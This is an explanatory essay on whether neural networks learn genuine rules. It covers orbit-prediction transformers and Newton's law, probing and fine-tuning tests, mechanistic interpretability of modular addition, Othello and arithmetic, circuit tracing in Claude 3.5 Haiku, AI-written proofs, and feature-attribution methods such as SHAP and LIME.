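None of the five formulas makes physical sense, and three don't contain the distance. When the researchers gave the true state to an oracle that only averages the two most similar known cases, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

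Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The table doesn't quite support that, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set. If a function has no short formula, a search for one will return a different poor approximation for each sample. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass in simulation units, which never exceeds 0.001, the second formula is practically a constant. The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not compute Newton's law, but not that it computed five other laws.

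The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass as an input. The force is proportional to this mass, but the positions hardly reveal it, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a far heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which in principle lets the network infer anything constant within a system. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions reveal both masses. The formula from that network was $m_1 e^{-r}$, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

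The study's claim is limited to the networks it tested. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that the team was asking whether such models had already got from prediction to a law ("have they done it so far?"), not whether they ever could.

### How the choice of input changed what the network learned

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the network, starting with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. The lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore initially no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

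Liu and colleagues tested how well it had done so with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers fitted to estimate some quantity. (The inductive bias probe is a different method, which retrains the network.) In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, the linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bins' lists with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map cannot work out distances, and therefore cannot work out gravity. They accept that the transformer might store the map in a less direct form. This seems likely, since it could hardly have predicted positions so well without some usable record of them.

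More data improves the map, but finer bins make it harder to learn. In small experiments with waves, doubling the number of bins took about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This caused another problem. To forecast a long orbit, a network has to feed its own predictions back in as inputs, and small errors soon sent the planet into the sun or off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors:

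$$L = \sum_i \big\| \vec r_{i+1} - f(\vec q_i, \vec q_{i-1}, \dots, \vec q_0) \big\|^2, \qquad \vec q_j = \vec r_j + \sigma\vec\epsilon_j$$

Here $\vec r_j$ is the true position at step $j$, $\vec q_j$ is the blurred position that the network $f$ receives, $\vec\epsilon_j$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred them.

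When the improved network could use the previous 100 positions, it still encoded the ellipse better than the force. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network's attention to the last two positions, the scores reversed, to about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. As the window grew from two positions to 100, the score for the ellipse rose steadily while the score for the force fell.

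A short calculation shows why two positions have this effect. Over a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Take $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, the values Liu and colleagues used, and a planet circling at a distance of 1. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it inward by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. Continuing a straight line takes only addition and subtraction, so gravity is the only difficult part left. A network that predicts accurately from two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force.

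### The better forecaster was the one that fitted ellipses

The network with the longer window made more accurate long forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that a fit to many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. In the example above, the planet moves about 0.2 per step, so an error of 0.01 along its path in one of the two positions changes its estimated speed by about 5%. A fit to 100 positions would largely average out such an error.

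An engineer who compared the two networks by their forecasts would have kept the one that fits ellipses, much as the background was the better predictor in the case of the cows and camels. The ellipse is much more reliable than a green background, though, because it holds exactly for every orbit in the data and fails only when something disturbs the planet. If a collision knocked the planet onto a new path, the long window would still contain mostly positions from the old ellipse for a while, whereas the short window would contain only new positions after two steps. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to cope better with such unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

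In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes more generally from the result that when a network has only one task, several quite different internal models may perform it equally well. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's equations, and nobody says they have failed to learn how balls fly.

### What fine-tuning and linear probes can establish

Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning tests whether a network can use what it has learned on a new task, which is often what people want from it. But fine-tuning also changes the network, so a bad result may come from the retraining. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared the two methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range. A linear probe on the unchanged network gave forces that had a correlation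 of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe applied directly to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so part of the result came from the network's own processing.

Internò and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the deeper layers carried less information about the planet's speed and distance but still carried information about the masses. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That is true of our own solar system, but the stars' masses varied in the 10,000 simulated systems used for the table of formulas.

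Fine-tuning can also make it look as if a network had already learned more than it had. In simulations of a supernova, which none of the networks predicted well, the linear probe recovered the gas's internal energy with correlations of only about 0.2 or less. A fully fine-tuned network reached 0.71, presumably because it had learned the new task from scratch.

A correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence for Newton's law than it sounds. It corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, and Liu and colleagues could read the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 from the network that mainly encoded ellipses. The two experiments used different data, but a score in this range is compatible with a network that does not use forces to make its predictions. Internò and colleagues also applied symbolic regression to their probe's output. The formula they single out contains the expected term $0.1/r^2$ and an extra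 sine term. A simpler formula on their list, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, describes a force that grows with distance. On the real planets, the probe's correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus, and it got the size of the force wrong by about 70% for Uranus.

Even a high-scoring linear probe can't establish that a network uses the quantity the probe reads. To establish that, researchers have to change the network's internal numbers and see whether its predictions change as the law of gravity requires. Neither group of researchers reports doing this for the orbits.

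### How much the researchers already knew

The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that the three design choices require little knowledge of the law the network is supposed to find. This is fair for two of them, because nearby places should have similar representations and small errors should not ruin a forecast, whatever the law is. But Liu and colleagues chose the third, a window of two positions, because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the present position and velocity determine what happens next, and two positions are just enough to give both.

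The window also suited their simplified data, which had one planet and a star that always had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, and the transformer had to infer the mass from the motion. This requires measuring an acceleration, which takes three positions, whereas two give only a velocity. A network limited to two positions therefore could not make accurate predictions on those data, however long it trained. Someone investigating an unknown law would not know in advance which window to choose, and would have chosen a longer one if guided by the forecasts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: a linear probe works only for someone who already knows what to look for.

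Earlier successes also depended on prior knowledge. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and others, who recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. Because the link between force and acceleration was already built in, the network had to learn only how the force depends on mass and distance.

In November 2026, Christou, Kar and colleagues tried milder forms of help in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of about the same size, trained it on 100,000 single-planet systems, and added different pieces of physics. The table gives the average error of its forecasts over 128 steps, in squared astronomical units. It also shows how far the forecasts drifted from the orbit's original angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant in a real orbit.

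| Version of the transformer | Error in position | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Also trained to report angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, with a module that compares pairs of bodies | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Each addition improved the forecasts. But even here, the version with the smallest position error followed the physics less closely than two others, which kept angular momentum more constant. These figures are averages of three training runs, and the standard version's results varied widely between runs. With five runs, training on angular momentum still lowered the error every time. Training on a comparable quantity that does not stay constant lowered it more in two of the five, so the conservation law itself may not be what helped.

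Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force, where 1 means exactly right. The standard transformer scored 0.34. A version with relative positions, also trained to predict how its internal numbers would change from one moment to the next, scored 0.54. This is a clear improvement, but it comes from a single pretrained network, and 0.54 is still poor for a force that always points at the star.

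Liu also suggests favouring Newton's law by using more varied tasks instead of a fixed limit on the window, which would hurt performance on tasks that need a long memory. Fitting ellipses fails once motion becomes chaotic, while Newton's law covers both elliptical and chaotic motion. But variety alone may not be enough. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical process, using three mixtures of training data. More complex data and larger models improved some results, but did not reliably make the networks accurate under conditions absent from the training data.

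## Rules and representations found inside trained networks

In the orbit study, researchers read the force of gravity from a network's internal numbers, but they did not change that force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. Reverse-engineering a network requires both steps. Researchers locate a quantity inside the network, predict what the output would be if that quantity had a different value, then change it and check the prediction. They have done this almost completely for a few tiny networks and only partly for large ones.

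### Why reading a quantity is not enough

A probe can read a quantity that does not affect the network's output. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, stores each in its own hidden unit, and outputs 2 times the first unit plus 0 times the second. A probe can recover $b$ perfectly from the second unit, even though changing that unit has no effect on the output.

Any network, trained or not, also preserves some information about its input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave lists of moves from the board game Othello to a network with random parameters, and trained linear probes to identify from its activations which squares held black or white discs. The probes were wrong about 27% to 29% of the squares. Guessing that every square is empty would have been wrong about 47% of them, so the probes recovered some information about the board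 even though the network had learned nothing about Othello.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The most complete case of reverse-engineering concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with over 220,000 parameters to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

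The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles with two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
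$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for the first angle, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the second. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, which is two o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer, with angle $\gamma$, the score

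$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma .$$

Two o'clock scores 1, three o'clock 0.87 and eight o'clock −1.

On a 113-hour clock, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be useful. The network avoids this problem by using five clocks at once, whose hands advance 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps per hour, where 113 steps make a full turn. If all five clocks count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

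To confirm this account, Nanda and colleagues edited the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had only been adding noise. Removing the ten combinations of hidden units that carry the cosines and sines of the sum raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

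Knowing the rule, the researchers could track how it developed during training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric rule formed over the next 8,000 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only after this, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A held-out test shortly before the jump would have suggested that the network had only memorised its examples, although the rule had already formed. Networks trained without that penalty or a similar measure never made the jump.

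*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, where a circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. Memorising requires some additional weight for every example, while one rule covers all the pairs with a fixed amount. In Sagawa and colleagues' account of Waterbirds, a preference for small weights favoured using the background. Modular addition has no such surface cue, because knowing one of the two numbers gives no information about the sum, and the same preference therefore led to the real rule.

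Other networks have learned related solutions. An image generator trained on a picture version of the task also combined periodic features through trigonometric identities, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026). But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis of one small network on one task took a great deal of manual work.

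### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is a harder case because the network has to keep track of a board it is never shown. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only a symbol for each square played, without the rules of the game.

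On new games, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then used probes with a hidden layer, which were wrong about as few as 1.7% of the squares. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its internal activity until the probe's output for one disc changed to the other colour. They then compared the network's next predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked as well for arrangements of discs that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. A network that had only stored common sequences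 of moves would have had none that led to these arrangements.

The linear probes in this experiment had error rates above 20% even on the trained network, because they classified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer changed the colour of a disc and left an average of 0.10 errors.

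The network probably uses simpler rules as well as its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game.

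The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### Giving the Othello network new tasks

The editing experiments test whether a network uses the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues used the inductive bias probe to test whether a network also relies on the board when it learns a new task. Their 12-layer transformer made legal moves 99.9% of the time. As with the orbits, they fine-tuned separate copies of the network on 100 small tasks, but here each task randomly assigned 0 or 1 to every board. Within each task, sequences that reached the same board through different orders of moves therefore had the same correct answer.

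They then compared the copies' answers to pairs of new sequences, using two measures:

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same board})$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different boards})$$

The first is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and the second is the bias towards distinguishing state. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first. All the test sequences contained the same moves in different orders, so a network could not succeed just by tracking which squares players had used.

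| Transformer | Respecting state (R-IB) | Distinguishing state (D-IB) |
|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| With pretraining on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Pretraining the network to predict legal moves did not make it more consistent about identical boards, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues propose that the network groups together boards that allow the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.458 for such pairs, compared with 0.625 for boards that allow different next moves. The grouping seems real, but it explains little of the decline, because even 0.625 is far below the 0.843 scored by the network without pretraining.

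Random answers may also make the second measure too harsh. A network that records the board square by square would tend to give similar answers for two boards that differ by one disc, which is sensible in most tasks but here counts as a failure to distinguish them. The first measure avoids this problem, because a network that learned each task from the board alone would always give identical boards the same answer. The score of 0.703 on this measure means that the copies sometimes gave identical boards different answers.

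On less artificial tasks, pretraining helped a great deal. The pretrained transformer identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without pretraining. In identifying which half of the board held more black discs, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. The network therefore carries information about the board into new tasks, but it does not rely on the board alone.

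### Arithmetic by many small rules

Both of these networks trained on a single task. Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of these models do arithmetic. They ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted. They used this method to identify the circuit for arithmetic. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average activity, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

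Most of these units follow a simple rule of thumb. One of them activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second unit raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers between 140 and 160, only 158, the correct answer, would be raised by all three, although no single unit computes the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to such heuristics, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

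To test the account, they switched off all the units that followed one heuristic. On problems where the heuristic applies, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. The remaining heuristics could often still produce the answer because most problems involve several. In one model, switching off 25 relevant units in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. When the main model got a sum wrong, the relevant heuristics were usually present but gave the correct answer too little support.

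The heuristics also developed differently from the trigonometric rule. In the one model whose training history was available, they accumulated gradually, and no general method later replaced them. This may be partly because all four models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so they cannot easily work digit by digit as children do on paper. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that receive digits separately might work differently.

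Some of these heuristics are part of addition itself rather than shortcuts. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. A model that adds by such rules has many correct pieces of arithmetic but lacks the procedure that unites them, and it can fail where the pieces do not quite fit together.

### Tracing one answer in a large model

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a more general way to analyse individual answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

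Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the first, with a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive at any moment. These units, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The largest such network for the model Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph showing how active features raised or lowered each other's activity. They keep about a tenth of the graph's nodes, which still explain about 80% of what the full graph explained, and group related features by hand. They then change the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

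One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though it appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model also used a shortcut that skips this step.

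A medical example is closer to classification. Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that was not named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. In another case the patient had signs of heart failure and the model suggested chest pain, but the graph did not show whether the model had compared diagnoses.

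Some features were surprisingly general. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The rule applies to both sums and citations, which is one mark of explanatory structure, although it covers only the last digit.

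But the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The best imitation of a smaller model produced the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. When the researchers study a single prompt, they cancel the imitation's errors with a correction that nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one word to another. Anthropic (2025) has since released the tools for use on other companies' open models, and again warns that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

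At the reported rate, someone who asks why a network assigned a particular label would get no satisfactory answer three times in four, and even a good answer might omit what determined the label. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model during a safety check, that would be only very modest evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Whether this amounts to understanding

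In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) argued that the patterns networks learn are more superficial than they seem. He denied that systems trained to play the video game Breakout, in which the player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball, have any concept of a wall. Admirers said that one such network had discovered the trick of tunneling through the wall, but Marcus cited a more advanced successor that failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. He also described tests in which 16 reading-comprehension models answered 75% of questions correctly, but only 36% after researchers inserted a distracting sentence into the passage.

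Freeborn also counts the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the linguist Emily Bender among the sceptics. Pearl argues that we cannot tell from associations alone what would happen if someone intervened, as with the storks and the birth rate. Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which imitate competent language without grasping its meaning. Defenders reply that networks solve many tasks nobody explicitly trained them to do, and that some degree of understanding best explains this.

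The Othello experiments count against the strongest sceptical claim, that a network trained only to continue sequences can learn nothing beyond associations between symbols. The network's training data were lists of moves, yet it formed a record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. The experiments do not refute Pearl's point about data in general. Every Othello position follows from the moves by fixed rules, so the data contained no misleading correlations like the one between storks and births.

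Freeborn, whose position lies between the two camps, holds that a system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of all the data and predicts better than chance. The network for modular addition clearly qualifies, because a list of its answers would have 12,769 entries, while five frequencies and a few identities reproduce them all. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, but a network that had only memorised its examples would not qualify.

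Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often have real understanding, but it is spread over fragments that each work locally, and its internal terms often differ from the natural variables of the subject. The arithmetic heuristics fit this description very well. So does the Othello network, if it switches to simpler rules late in the game. The modular addition network fits only the second part of the hypothesis, since it works with angles instead of whole numbers but uses a single rule for all cases. Fragmentation therefore isn't inevitable, and may depend on whether partial rules are enough to lower the loss.

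A weakness of the hypothesis is that it fits almost any mixture of successes and failures. To be useful for a particular classifier, it would have to predict where the fragments stop working. Internal analysis can sometimes help make that prediction, but people who rely on the classifier would need it before an unusual case arises.

### Proofs written by AI models

Mathematical results from 2026 add evidence to this debate. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. One problem is deciding whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three that add up to zero. Straightforward methods take a number of steps proportional to $n^2$, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. It also lowers the exponent for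 finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

The model cannot have copied this result, because the field had assumed the opposite. Even if it recombined known techniques, people do the same in many proofs. In 2018 Marcus suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall. Results like these make that hard to maintain, and they make "parrot" a poor description of the systems that produced them.

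AI-generated proofs are much weaker evidence about classifiers, because a proof is an explanation that the system produces as its output. Readers can check each step without knowing anything about the network that wrote it, and sometimes a computer can check the steps. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, November 2026) describes another AI result, OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, and it would be just as valid if the model had found it through thousands of disconnected heuristics.

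A classifier outputs only a label, such as "malignant", with no steps to check. Whether the label rests on explanatory structure depends on the rule inside the network. A network can learn explanatory structure without being able to explain its outputs, or the reverse. The modular addition network follows an exact and general rule but can output only a number, so people had to extract the explanation themselves. A language model might write a flawless proof and still subtract 68 from 226 with a bag of heuristics.

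A classifier could produce a written reason along with its label. A doctor can check an argument about the tumour against the scan and the biopsy, but even a correct argument may not describe how the network computed the label.

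## Explaining one classification by varying its inputs

Tracing an answer through a network's internal steps takes a lot of work and often fails. People normally receive explanations from easier procedures, which use only the relationship between input and output. These explanations are called post-hoc because a separate procedure produces them after the model has answered. The most popular kind is feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its share in the output. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey for *Position*, 71% had used feature attribution in a recent project.

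### Slopes and heatmaps

For pictures very close to a given one, a deep network's score behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights show how much each pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to explain single classifications. For a picture $I_0$ and a label $c$ with score $S_c$, they calculated

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

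which contains one slope for each pixel. A saliency map shows the size of each slope as brightness, so the bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. It takes one backward pass through the network, much like a step of training.

The bright pixels often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used these pixels to draw boxes around objects in a competition and got 46.4% of the pictures wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner's network, theirs was trained without any pictures that marked an object's location. But attackers use the same slopes to make adversarial examples, so a map can describe the network correctly and still highlight pixels that mean nothing to a person.

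A slope also describes only small changes. Consider a score that adds two cues but cannot exceed 1, so that $f = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$. When both cues are 1, a small drop in either one leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are zero, even though the score would be 0 without the cues. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as an all-black picture, to the actual input $x$:

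$$\phi_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Each cue gets 0.5 with a baseline of (0, 0), but both get zero with a baseline of (1, 0), because the score is already 1 at that baseline. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum, without using slopes. It runs many randomly altered copies of the input through the model and fits the sum to the outputs. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) quotes an example from LIME's inventors, in which a model predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to trust the model.

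### SHAP, and two models with the same explanation

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Let $v(J)$ be the model's average output when the features in the group $J$ keep their actual values and the others vary at random, as they do in the data. With $d$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J \,\subseteq\, \text{features without } j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\big).$$

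In other words, one fixes the features one at a time, measures how much the average output changes when feature $j$ is fixed, and averages this change over all possible orders. With 10 features, there are 1,024 groups of features to evaluate. With 784 pixels, there are about $10^{236}$, so software has to sample the groups or treat patches of pixels as single features.

Take two yes/no features that are independent and are each 1 half the time, and two models with these outputs:

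| Features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Model A requires both features, while model B only checks whether they match. Consider an input with features (1, 1). In model A, fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, and fixing the second as well raises it to 1. The first feature contributes 0.25 if it is fixed first and 0.5 if it is fixed second, an average of 0.375. In model B, fixing the first feature leaves the average output at 0.25, and fixing the second as well raises it to 1. The first feature contributes 0 if it is fixed first and 0.75 if it is fixed second, which also averages 0.375. By symmetry, the second feature gets 0.375 in both models.

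The person gets the same explanation from both models, and would probably conclude that losing both features would lower the score. The score would fall to 0 in model A but stay at 1 in model B.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which contains a proof that only one way of dividing credit among features has three reasonable properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Different models can still have the same division of credit, even when the scores are calculated correctly.

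The scores are unique only after someone decides what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. At (1, 1), the version of SHAP defined above gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0. Another version, which lets the absent features vary only in ways that fit the known ones, gives each feature 0.25. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on such choices and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

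### Rules and nearest alternatives

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, later proposed a method that gives rules instead of scores (*Anchors*, 2018). An anchor is a condition that is almost sufficient for the model's answer, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments". Its precision is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the same label as the case being explained, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the condition. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's answers to new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw weighted sums or no explanation.

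A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different label, ideally the closest one. If $c_f(x)$ is the label that model $f$ gives to $x$, the search is for the smallest change $v$ that satisfies

$$c_f(x_0 + v) \neq c_f(x_0).$$

For a refused loan, the explanation might be "the bank would have accepted you if your annual income had been 3,000 higher". For a photograph, the closest picture that the network labels differently is often an adversarial example.

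Neither method distinguishes model A from model B at (1, 1). If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", the anchor "both features are 1" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25% in both models. The closest counterfactuals are also the same, since changing either feature turns the answer to "no". Running the model once on (0, 0) would show which of the two it is.

### A heatmap that exposed a shortcut

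Attribution methods have nonetheless revealed shortcuts that accuracy tests missed. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with a classifier that used an older technique, Fisher vectors. Both were trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were very good at recognising horses.

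The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until every pixel has a share. For the deep network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For the older classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. People had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. The case resembles that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioners for cues.

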